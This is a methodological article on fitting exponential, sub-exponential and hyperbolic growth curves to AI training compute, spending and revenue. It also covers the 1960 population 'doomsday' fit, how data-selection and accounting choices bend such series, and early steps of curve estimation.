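# Fitting sub-exponential and super-exponential growth curves to AI compute, investment and revenue

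## Exponential, sub-exponential and super-exponential growth

A growth curve is a formula for how a quantity changes over time. Technology forecasters pick the curve that lies closest to past data and extend it beyond the last observation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of this kind and found that growth curves had remained popular over the previous decade. In artificial intelligence (AI), people commonly extend three series: training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), company spending on data centres and chips, and the revenue of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

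The choice of curve matters in practice because curves with the same level and slope today can give very different values within a few years. A quantity that is now $100 billion and growing at a rate of fourfold a year will reach $6.4 trillion in three years if that rate holds. If each doubling instead takes about 15% longer than the one before, the quantity will reach only about $2.1 trillion. If each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, it will reach about $740 trillion, several times the yearly output of the world economy.

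### Growth rates, doubling times and log plots

A quantity's proportional growth rate is its increase per unit of time divided by its current size. A firm whose revenue goes from $10 billion to $15 billion in a year has grown by 50%, and so has a firm that goes from $10 million to $15 million. Exponential growth is growth at a constant proportional rate. The amount added each period increases only because the quantity itself does.

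Mathematicians prefer to measure the growth rate at an instant because it makes the formulas simpler. A quantity that multiplies by m every year at a steady pace has an instantaneous rate of ln m, where ln is the natural logarithm. For fourfold growth, the rate is ln 4, or about 1.39 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the rate, which gives half a year for fourfold growth, since two doublings make a factor of four. The "rule of 70" is a familiar version of this formula that divides 70 by the percentage growth per year to get the doubling time in years. It works for slow growth but fails badly for AI series. Fourfold growth is an increase of 300% a year, so the rule gives a doubling time of less than three months instead of six.

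A log plot is a chart whose vertical axis gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The slope of a line on this chart shows the proportional growth rate. Exponential growth has a constant proportional rate, so it appears as a straight line. In sub-exponential growth, the proportional rate falls as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last and the line bends downwards. In super-exponential growth, the proportional rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the line bends upwards. On an ordinary chart, all three can curve upwards and be hard to tell apart by eye.

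### One equation for the three cases

A single equation covers all three kinds of growth:

dY/dt = rY^p

In the equation dY/dt = rY^p, Y is the quantity, dY/dt is the speed at which it grows, r is a positive constant, and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by Y gives the proportional growth rate, g = rY^(p − 1). When p is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. As Y rises, the rate falls if p is below 1 (sub-exponential growth) and rises if p is above 1 (super-exponential growth).

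The equation reached present-day forecasting largely through epidemiology. *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease outbreaks* (Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell, 2015) used it to model the cumulative number of cases early in an outbreak, with p between 0 and 1. Epidemiologists had usually assumed exponential growth for that phase, but many outbreaks grew more slowly. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) reports estimates of p of about 0.4 for foot-and-mouth disease on farms in Uruguay, an average of about 0.6 for the districts of West Africa during the Ebola epidemic, and above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco. The equation also allows values of p above 1, so a forecaster of AI can estimate from the data whether growth is sub-exponential or super-exponential.

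To solve the equation, move the Y terms to one side and integrate from today's value Y₀ to the value at a time t from now. For p = 1 the result is the familiar exponential:

Y = Y₀ e^(rt)

For any other p it is

Y^(1 − p) = Y₀^(1 − p) + (1 − p)rt

which becomes easier to use after a rewrite in terms of today's proportional growth rate, g₀ = rY₀^(p − 1):

Y = Y₀ [1 + (1 − p)g₀t]^(1/(1 − p))

A practical reason to prefer g₀ to r is that r depends on the units of Y unless p is exactly 1. An analyst who works in dollars and one who works in billions of dollars will get the same g₀ and p from the same data, but different values of r.

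When p is below 1, the bracket grows linearly and Y rises as a power of time. Y follows a straight line when p = 0, roughly the square of time when p = 0.5, and roughly the fifth power when p = 0.8. It grows without limit, but any growing exponential eventually overtakes it.

When p is above 1, the factor (1 − p) is negative and the bracket shrinks towards zero. The exponent outside the bracket is negative too, so Y goes to infinity as the bracket vanishes. That happens at

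t* = 1 / [(p − 1)g₀]

This is the singularity date, and growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. Faster current growth or a larger p brings the date closer. The date is a property of the formula and not in itself a forecast, because real limits stop any quantity measured in dollars or chips before it becomes infinite.

### Doublings that shrink or stretch

The solution also says how long each doubling lasts. The time from Y to 2Y is

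[(2^(1 − p) − 1) / ((1 − p)r)] × Y^(1 − p)

The next doubling starts from 2Y instead of Y, which multiplies the expression for the doubling time by 2^(1 − p). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the last, regardless of the units or the size of the quantity. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extrapolates the "time horizon" of AI systems, as measured by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. In the paper's super-exponential case, each successive doubling takes 10% less time, and in its sub-exponential case, 10% more. Setting 2^(1 − p) equal to 0.9 gives p of about 1.15 for the super-exponential case, and setting it equal to 1.1 gives about 0.86 for the sub-exponential case.

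| Each doubling, compared with the last | Growth exponent p | Time to the singularity, in lengths of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 0.86 | none |
| the same | 1 | none |
| 5% shorter | 1.07 | 20 |
| 10% shorter | 1.15 | 10 |
| 20% shorter | 1.32 | 5 |
| 50% shorter | 2 | 2 |

The last column is the sum of all the doubling times. If the next doubling takes one unit of time and each later one takes 0.9 times as long, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 10. Making each doubling just 10% shorter than the last therefore turns an exponential into a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

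Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast depends heavily on which growth curve is assumed. Their median doubling time in March 2025 was 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the singularity, when the time horizon becomes infinite, comes 45 months later, at the end of 2028. Lifland's median requirement for a "superhuman coder" was only a horizon of 10 working years, up from 15 minutes, which is a little over 16 doublings. These would take about six years at a constant doubling time, three if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and fourteen if each is 10% longer. These estimates use only their medians and leave out their adjustments for cost, speed and AI's own contribution to research. Lifland gave the exponential and super-exponential cases 45% each, Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%, and both gave the sub-exponential case 10%. They say the forecast rests substantially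 on intuitive judgement. A successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), moved the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it treats AI's effect on AI research differently.

### The $100 billion example

In the opening example, today's level Y₀ is $100 billion and today's growth rate g₀ is ln 4, or 1.386 a year. For p = 0.8, the bracket after three years is 1 + 0.2 × 1.386 × 3 = 1.832 and the exponent is 1/0.2 = 5. The fifth power of 1.832 is about 20.6, so the quantity has reached about $2.1 trillion. For p = 1.2, the bracket is 1 − 0.832 = 0.168 and the exponent is −5, so the quantity has grown by a factor of about 7,400. In this case the singularity is 1/(0.2 × 1.386), or about 3.6, years from now.

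| | One year ago | Today | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | $20 billion | $100 billion | $340 billion | $910 billion | $2.1 trillion |
| p = 1 | $25 billion | $100 billion | $400 billion | $1.6 trillion | $6.4 trillion |
| p = 1.2 | $29 billion | $100 billion | $507 billion | $5.7 trillion | $740 trillion |

One year out, the highest figure is only one and a half times the lowest, but three years out it is about 360 times. A fairly rough estimate of last year's figure would be compatible with all three rows, so it could not be used to choose between them.

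"Fourfold a year" here means the growth rate at this moment. Over the coming year, only the exponential curve multiplies by four, while the sub-exponential curve multiplies by 3.4 and the super-exponential curve by 5.1. Using last year's measured multiple as today's rate in the formula assumes that p is 1.

The current doubling time gives a quicker way to derive the 3.6 years. It is ln 2 divided by the current growth rate, which is the time a doubling would take if that rate held. Under the growth equation, it changes at a constant rate of (1 − p) × ln 2 years per year. In the example, it starts at six months. With p = 1.2, it falls by about 1.7 months a year and reaches zero after 3.6 years. With p = 0.8, it rises by about 1.7 months a year and reaches about eleven months after three years.

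Exponential forecasts can fail quickly even when p is only slightly below 1. Chowell and Viboud simulated 500 outbreaks with p = 0.96, at which each doubling takes less than 3% longer than the last. They fitted an exponential to the first three generations of infection (15 days) and extended it over the next three. The forecasts diverged from the simulated outbreaks within those three generations.

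### Curves outside the equation

Hyperbolic growth is one form of super-exponential growth. Another is double-exponential growth, in which the proportional growth rate itself grows exponentially with time:

Y = Y₀ exp[(g₀/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

The constant c is the speed at which the growth rate rises. The curve accelerates forever but has a finite value on every date. Suppose the $100 billion quantity followed a double exponential that accelerated today as fast as the p = 1.2 hyperbola. It would reach about $66 trillion after three years and about $540 trillion at the moment of the hyperbola's singularity. These amounts are absurdly large but finite. The double exponential has no singularity because its feedback is weaker. Its growth rate rises only with the logarithm of Y, while the hyperbola's rises as a power of Y.

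Two other well-known curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, level off at a ceiling, K. On the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Far below K, that share is close to zero, so the early part of the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Absolute growth peaks at half the ceiling. On the Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls with the logarithm of Y and so decays exponentially over time. The slowdown is visible on a log plot from the start, and absolute growth peaks at about 37% of the ceiling. Both curves are sub-exponential in the broad sense because their growth rates fall, but unlike in the p < 1 case, Y can double only a finite number of times.

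A kinked exponential consists of two exponential segments with different growth rates that meet at a break date. If the later rate is higher, the series can be mistaken for a smoothly accelerating curve.

| Curve | Proportional growth rate | Shape on a log plot | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-exponential, p < 1 | rY^(p − 1), falling | bends down | no ceiling, ever longer doublings |
| Exponential, p = 1 | r, constant | straight | no ceiling, equal doublings |
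| Hyperbolic, p > 1 | rY^(p − 1), rising | bends up until vertical | infinite at a finite date |
| Double exponential | g₀e^(ct), rising | bends up | finite on every date |
| Kinked exponential | constant, with one jump | two straight pieces | set by the later piece |
| Logistic | r(1 − Y/K), falling | nearly straight, then flat | levels off at K |
| Gompertz | r ln(K/Y), falling | bends down from the start | levels off at K |

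### The population hyperbola of 1960

The most famous hyperbola in forecasting has just passed its singularity date. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in the journal *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

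N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%, a close fit for a formula with three constants that covers two thousand years. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* restates the fit as a growth equation, and in the notation used here p is almost exactly 2.

Von Foerster and his colleagues expected p to be above 1 because people communicate and cooperate. They argued that a larger population is therefore better at mastering its environment and grows faster. Biologists usually assumed instead that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle, which leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues also observed that the fit had been stable for a long time. By their reckoning, Napoleon could have used the population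 figures of his day to place the singularity within 30 years of the date they calculated.

With p close to 2, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives rounded doubling times of 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that von Foerster's paper gives the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years.

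Even that margin was too narrow, because it assumes that the formula is right and the estimates of past population are sound. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) fitted a hyperbola with p fixed at 2 to a different compilation of historical data, and the fitted constants put the singularity at about 2044. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well by eye if the exponent is raised from 0.99 to 1.17.

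Nielsen infers from his fit that one mechanism must have governed both the slow growth and the fast growth. On an ordinary chart a hyperbola looks like a long stagnation followed by an explosion, but he calls this an illusion, because plotting 1/N instead of N turns a hyperbola with p = 2 into a single straight line falling to zero. The geometry is sound, and the reciprocal plot is a useful check for hyperbolic growth. The inference to a single mechanism is much weaker, since several causes acting one after another could produce a line that is straight to within the error of ancient population estimates.

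Nielsen also lists how long each additional billion people took, which shows how the population left the 1960 curve. The table below compares the resulting dates with those from the formula. The growth rates are averages calculated from the same intervals.

| World population | Reached in | Due on the 1960 formula | Growth per year since the previous billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | about 1930 | 1933 | 0.5% |
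| 3 billion | 1959 | 1964 | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 1980 | 1.9% |
| 5 billion | 1987 | 1989 | 1.7% |
| 6 billion | 1999 | 1996 | 1.5% |
| 7 billion | 2012 | 2000 | 1.2% |

For three decades the doomsday formula seemed, if anything, to underestimate world population. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms puts the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the singularity. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, dates the first faltering to about 1993. But in an interview reported by the Slovenian news site 24ur in *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, Cohen points out that the population growth rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, almost as the article came out. The slowdown took thirty years to show in the size of the population, partly because the population had been running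 ahead of the formula.

A reader who looks only at the intervals in the table could also mistake the period after 1974 for one of accelerating growth. Each new billion still arrived sooner than the last, in 13 years and then in 12, but the proportional growth rate was already falling. Hyperbolic growth requires that rate to keep rising, and it stopped rising well before the absolute increases began to shrink.

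The formula gives a world population of about 205 billion at the start of 2026. The actual figure this year is about 8.3 billion, according to 24ur. Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine or crowding, and Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for that possibility. The 1960 article did call for cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, and Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was then, but the fitted equation had no term for such a change. The United Nations now expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, as Origo reported in *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

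## Building the data series

"AI compute" and "AI revenue" can each refer to several different data series, and an analyst's choice among them may change whether growth looks exponential before any curve is fitted. Von Foerster and his colleagues hardly faced this choice, because world population is the number of people alive.

### Five measures of compute

The main public source on training compute is the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The database listed 3,545 models in June 2026, according to its guide, *Inclusion*. Epoch has estimated the training compute of many of them in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform). An analyst can build four series from these estimates and a fifth from data on chips.

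| Series | What one point measures | What can distort its shape |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | the training compute of one model | changes in which models enter the database |
| Record so far | the largest training run up to that date | long flat stretches and sudden steps |
| Running top ten | a model among the ten largest at its release | a bar that depends on earlier models |
| Sum over all models | all training compute in a period | large runs missing from the data |
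| Installed stock of chips | the computing power in place at a date | retirements, and chips used for other work |

The record so far is hard to fit because it changes so rarely. Poleg publishes it month by month in *Frontier training compute*. In a table of 428 notable models from Epoch AI, the record took only ten values between OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, so a monthly series for that period has 63 points but only ten measurements. The average growth rate also depends heavily on the end date. It is about 3.0x a year from GPT-3 to the end of January 2025, when Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra still held the record, but about 4.4x if the period ends 17 days later, when Grok 3 came out.

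The sum of training compute over all models measures the training effort of the whole field, but a few very large models account for most of it. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Ultra make up about two-thirds of the compute in Epoch AI's table for 2023. Epoch AI warns that the number of published models above a low threshold, such as 10²³ FLOP today, could easily be four times its projections. An error of that size would make a count of models badly wrong, but it would change the sum much less than one large undisclosed training run would.

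Training compute series normally cover only the final training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. If that ratio has risen over time, a series of final runs understates the growth in development compute.

The installed stock of chips can grow at a different rate from the compute used to train each model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips grows 2.3x a year, while the computing power used for frontier training runs grows 2.4x a year. The compute of a run is its computing power multiplied by its duration, and Epoch AI found that durations had also grown, by about 1.5x a year since 2018. Once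 developers stop lengthening their runs, growth in the per-model series will slow even if they keep adding hardware at the same pace.

### Which models count

Most of Epoch's published trends use "notable" models. A model qualifies if it has, for example, more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users or state-of-the-art performance. It also qualifies if its training cost exceeds both $1 million in 2023 dollars and 1% of the most expensive model's training cost.

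These criteria favour different models in different years. A small model from 2015 has had a decade to collect 5,000 citations, while an equally influential one from 2026 has had a few months. Epoch can also take months to add less prominent releases. Recent entries therefore lean towards large and expensive models, which steepens the end of the curve. Epoch's fits also leave out models without a compute estimate. If secrecy keeps some of the largest models out of the fits, the end of the curve flattens, but nobody knows whether this cancels the first bias.

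The rule for selecting frontier models affects the growth estimate even more. In *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024), Epoch AI compared two rules on the same data from 2010 to May 2024. Its older rule kept models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean log compute in a two-year window, and gave growth of 3.7x a year. Keeping models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released gave 5.3x. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 36. Changing the cutoff from the top ten to anywhere between the top 5 and the top 20 made little difference, with estimates from 5.15x to 5.44x.

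Cottier and colleagues tried several rules for selecting models when analyzing training costs. Selecting models by their distance from the compute trend gave a flatter cost curve than the other rules did, because it set an artificially flat floor and excluded many early models. When an analyst uses a trend line to choose the data, the fitted curve will partly reproduce that line.

A running top ten avoids that problem but makes neighbouring points dependent, because a model enters only if it is larger than the tenth-largest model before it. A burst of very large models permanently raises this threshold and excludes moderate models that would have qualified a year earlier. A method that treats the points as independent draws around a trend will therefore overstate how much information they contain.

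The top-ten rule also needs at least ten earlier models for comparison. If the ranking starts in 2010, the first ten models qualify however little compute they used. In Epoch's table they range from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a 150-fold spread. The threshold then rises quickly as larger models replace them in the top ten, so the series can show a rapid start followed by a false slowdown. Ranking the full history and then cutting the early years is safer, although Epoch's coverage before 2010 is sparse. Epoch used this order in its analysis of what drives compute growth. It removed models fine-tuned from an earlier one, then those outside the top ten, then those from before 2018, which left 63 models.

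Dropping the fine-tuned models prevents one training run from taking several of the top ten places. Otherwise, Google's PaLM and three models built on it (Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM) would hold four of those places in late 2022, all with nearly the same compute.

Past data can change too. Epoch's 2024 analysis excluded two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as outliers with exceptionally high compute. Including them lowered the recent growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. But Epoch's later table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only a tenth of the figure for a Google translation model released a year earlier, so Epoch must have cut its estimate sharply. Epoch has also changed its definitions. The citation threshold was once 1,000, and an older version of the database page defined frontier models as the top five at release, whereas Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*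 (2025) uses the top ten. Repeating a fit on a new download can therefore give a different curve even if no new model has appeared.

### Running totals

A flow is an amount per period, such as this year's spending on chips. A running total adds up all the flow since some starting date. Suppose the flow is f₀ at the start and grows exponentially at rate g. The total after t years is

C = (f₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

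and its proportional growth rate, which is the flow divided by the total, is

g / (1 − e^(−gt))

As time passes, e^(−gt) shrinks towards zero, so the running total's growth rate approaches g, the growth rate of the exponential flow.

A running total counted from zero at first grows faster than the flow it adds up, even when the flow is exactly exponential. If the flow grows fourfold a year, the total is growing 16x a year after six months, 6.3x after one year and 4.4x after two. On a log plot the total bends downwards, which looks like sub-exponential growth. This false pattern lasts longer when the flow grows more slowly. If the flow grows 30% a year, the total is still growing 62% a year after three years and 43% after five.

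The bend comes entirely from starting the total at zero on an arbitrary date. The total obeys the equation

dC/dt = gC + f₀

and the constant f₀ speeds up its growth while C is small. To remove it, the analyst can add an estimate of everything that came before the starting date. If the flow had always grown at rate g, that missing amount is f₀/g, or about 0.72 of a year's flow at the starting level in the fourfold case. With this amount added, the total is exactly exponential.

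Totals also respond late to a change in growth. Suppose a flow has grown fourfold a year for a long time and suddenly slows to doubling each year. If the total is 1 when it slows, it will be 2^(t + 1) − 1 after t years.

| Years after the slowdown | Total | Current growth of the flow | Current growth of the total | Total compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | falls from 4x to 2x a year | 4.0x a year | 4.0x |
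| 1 | 3 | 2x a year | 2.5x a year | 3.0x |
| 2 | 7 | 2x a year | 2.2x a year | 2.3x |
| 3 | 15 | 2x a year | 2.1x a year | 2.1x |

If a flow's growth slows from 4x to 2x a year, the cumulative total triples over the next year and is still growing at about 2.5x a year at the end of it. The sharp break in the flow becomes a smooth bend in the total, so an analyst who looks only at the total may choose a sub-exponential curve where a kinked exponential would be right. If the flow's growth instead speeds up from 2x to 4x a year, then a year later the total is growing at only about 3.0x a year, and its gradual acceleration looks like super-exponential growth.

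An installed stock is a running total minus retired equipment. If owners retire a fraction d of the stock each year, the stock's growth rate still approaches the flow's growth rate, g, and the distortion from a wrong starting value fades at rate g + d instead of g.

Even when the total and the flow both follow the growth equation, their growth exponents usually differ. If the total has exponent p, the flow has exponent 2 − 1/p. For example, a total with p = 0.8 has a flow with exponent 0.75, and a total with p = 1.2 has a flow with exponent about 1.17. The two exponents are equal only at p = 1, so every estimate of p should be labeled with the series it describes.

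### Why totals look too certain

An ordinary least squares fit to a running total looks much more precise than it is, because the method assumes that errors are independent. An error in one week's figure stays in every later total, so neighbouring totals share most of their errors.

King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, used simulated epidemics to compare fits to weekly and cumulative case counts. They generated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of measurement noise. They then fitted a model without random variation to each kind of count to estimate the basic reproduction number, which is how many people one case infects when nobody is immune. Both kinds gave fairly accurate estimates on average, but the 99% confidence intervals from the cumulative counts contained the true value only about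 25% of the time.

King and colleagues give three reasons. The method ignored the dependence between successive errors. It also greatly underestimated the measurement noise, because a running total is smooth even when the weekly counts are not. Finally, the model treated the epidemic as deterministic, so the uncertainty of its forecasts grew too slowly with time. Fitting the same model to weekly counts would not fix this third problem. They recommend never fitting a model to cumulative data.

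Published estimates for the West African Ebola epidemic show the same pattern. The review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* found that the median interval was about 85% narrower in 11 models fitted to cumulative counts than in five other models. The comparison is loose because the two groups differed in more than their data.

When only cumulative totals are available, an analyst can often recover the flow by dividing the increase between two totals by the number of days between them. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* does this with case totals that the World Health Organization updated every two to nine days. The method works well when the totals are sums of recorded flows, but badly when each total is a separate rough estimate, as with some figures for installed chips, because the difference is small and contains the large errors of both totals.

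The analyst can still use the growth equation with a cumulative total as Y, as epidemiologists did when they introduced it. In that case, dY/dt is fitted to the new cases, or new spending, in each period.

### What counts as revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company books for a period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year. OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Information's *The Math Behind Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic does much the same but, according to The Decoder, adds monthly subscription revenue multiplied by 12.

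In a growing company, the run rate at the end of a year exceeds the year's recognised revenue. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of m per year, the ratio between them is m ln m / (m − 1), which is 1.39 for doubling and 1.85 for fourfold growth. Using recognised revenue for the early years and a year-end run rate for the latest one therefore creates a false acceleration. With steady fourfold growth, the last step appears as 7.4x. A year's revenue belongs near the middle of the year, because plotting it at the end of December shifts a fourfold trend by about a factor of two.

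Run rate and recognised revenue can also be used to check each other. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those figures implies about $3.6 billion of revenue over the year, but the company recognised $4.59 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Daily Sabah, 2026). Either growth was faster early in the year than late, or the run-rate figures are somewhat off. You and Bye warn that the reported dates and amounts are uncertain.

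OpenAI and Anthropic also book cloud sales differently. Anthropic books them gross. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI books sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud net, recording only its 20% share as revenue. On its own sales, OpenAI reports revenue before paying Microsoft 20%, according to The Decoder.

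Whether a company books revenue gross or net depends on whether it acts as the principal, which controls the customer relationship and answers for the product, or as an agent. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. A person familiar with OpenAI's numbers told Semafor that booking revenue gross would add as much as $8 billion to the company's run rate.

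It is less clear how much net booking would reduce Anthropic's revenue. A source told Axios that the reduction would be 6–10%, but Anthropic's later stock-market filing suggests a larger one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reported that Anthropic's fees to sales partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. That increase alone equals about 17% of revenue, though some of the fees may have gone to partners other than the cloud providers.

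The same filing shows that cloud partners' share of Anthropic's sales rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, so gross revenue has grown slightly faster than net revenue. If partners kept about 35% of these sales throughout, the yearly growth multiple would be about 5% lower on a net basis, for example 9.5x instead of 10x. The booking method therefore has very little effect on the shape of Anthropic's curve, though it matters a good deal when comparing the two companies. It also adds a little growth to a combined series, such as You and Bye's, as Anthropic's share of that series rises.

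### Prices and plans

Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so a series in nominal dollars (dollars not adjusted for price changes) can accelerate even when the quantity bought grows at a constant rate. Suppose a company buys 60% more servers every year. While prices are flat, its spending also grows by 60% a year. If a component shortage then raises server prices by 25% a year, spending doubles every year and the line on a log plot gets steeper, although server purchases are still growing by 60%. If prices instead jump once and then stay flat, spending growth rises temporarily and then falls back to 60%, which looks like a spurt and a slowdown even though growth in server purchases never changed.

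Dividing spending by a price index removes the effect of price changes, but the right index depends on the question. A general inflation index shows the burden that the spending places on the rest of the economy. An index of server prices shows how many servers the spending bought. An index of the price of computing power also accounts for better chips, so it can fall even while servers become more expensive. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.38 a year. At that rate, spending that doubles every year buys about 2.8 times as much computing power each year as the year before.

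Other choices change the level of a series but hardly affect its growth rate. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run's share of that cost, plus energy, was only $40 million. Across frontier models, the purchase cost grew by 2.5x a year, and the training run's share plus energy grew by 2.4x.

Planned spending belongs in a separate series from past spending. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a *New York Times* tally that values the company's agreements for compute, chips and data centres over the coming decade at up to $807 billion. Some of the agreements are conditional, and the company may spend less. Even a firm plan for the current year is a forecast,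 and adding it to a series of past spending makes the last growth rate partly a guess. It is fairer to compare the plan with the one the same company announced at the same point a year earlier.

Adding figures across companies can count the same hardware twice. Amazon buys chips and Anthropic rents them, so Amazon's capital expenditure and Anthropic's compute bill both include the cost of those chips.

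### A checklist for documenting a series

- State what one data point measures, in which unit, and whether the series is a flow, a stock or a running total. For a total, give the starting date and an estimate of what came before it.
- List the selection steps in order, with the number of observations left after each.
- Save the data with the download date and the definitions in force at the time.
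- Mark each value as reported, estimated or planned, and keep plans out of the fit.
- Give the period that each value covers and plot it near the middle of that period.
- For revenue, say whether it is recognised or run-rate and gross or net, and do not switch within a series.
- For money, say whether the dollars are nominal, and name any price index.
- Note what is probably missing, especially undisclosed large models and late additions, and which way the gap would bend the curve.
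- Build the series a second time under another reasonable definition, and report whether it still bends in the same direction.

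## Estimating the curves and comparing them

After documenting a series, an analyst fits several curves and checks which ones the data support. Tsai and colleagues note that technology forecasters have no generally accepted best method, so it makes sense to start with the simplest curve and add flexibility only when the fit is visibly wrong.

### A straight line through the logs

The simplest fit is

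ln Y = a + gt

where t is time in years, a is the log of the level at t = 0, and g is the growth rate. Ordinary least squares chooses the a and g that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The yearly multiple is then e^g. The method assumes that the growth rate was the same throughout the period and that the points scatter around the line by roughly the same percentage everywhere.

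When growth has not been constant, the method still returns a growth rate, averaged over the period the analyst chose. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), for example, the time horizon doubles about every 197 days over the full series but every 131 days for models since 2023.

The residuals (the gaps between the points and the line) usually reveal the problem. If the $100 billion quantity from the opening example has followed the p = 1.2 hyperbola exactly, a line fitted to the logs of its five yearly values from four years ago to today leaves the earliest value 17% above the line, the middle one about 15% below it, and today's 20% above it. Random errors would not normally produce this pattern. A series that bends upwards leaves high residuals at both ends and low ones in the middle, and a series that bends downwards does the opposite.

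### Adding a squared term

A squared-time term lets the line bend:

ln Y = a + bt + ct²

The growth rate at time t is now b + 2ct, so a positive c means that growth is speeding up and a negative c that it is slowing down. Under the growth equation, the growth rate g changes by (p − 1)g² per year. Setting this equal to 2c gives a quick conversion:

p ≈ 1 + 2c/g²

with g measured near the middle of the data.

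The squared term is useful for detecting curvature but poor for forecasting, because it assumes that the growth rate changes by the same amount every year. None of the curves in the first section does that for long. For the $100 billion quantity, a quadratic with the same level, slope and curvature today as the p = 1.2 hyperbola gives about $36 trillion after three years, while the hyperbola gives $740 trillion. For sub-exponential growth, the quadratic eventually peaks and then falls. When matched to the p = 0.8 curve, it peaks 3.6 years from now, although that curve never stops growing.

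Nor can a significant c distinguish a smooth acceleration from a single jump in the growth rate.

### Searching for a break

A kinked exponential handles that jump directly:

ln Y = a + g₁t + (g₂ − g₁) × max(0, t − b)

The growth rate is g₁ until the break date b and g₂ afterwards. A discontinuous exponential adds a constant to every value after b, so the level can jump as well. For any fixed b, both models are ordinary regressions. The analyst therefore runs the regression for every plausible break date and keeps the date with the smallest squared error.

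This search always finds a best date, even in a series that never had a break. With fifty candidate dates, one will usually fall next to a chance run of high or low points. Breaks near the end of the series are the least reliable, because a few observations then determine the recent growth rate. Epoch AI required at least ten points on each side of the break when it fitted training compute. Even so, for notable models, its interval for growth after the break ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year.

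### Raw values or logs

Everything so far has used logs. Fitting a curve to the raw values instead can give a very different result. Suppose a series goes 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, and a curve misses every point by 10%. In logs, the five misses count almost equally. In raw units, the first miss is 0.1 and the last is 25.6, so the last point accounts for 94% of the total squared error. A least squares fit to raw values therefore depends mostly on the last point or two.

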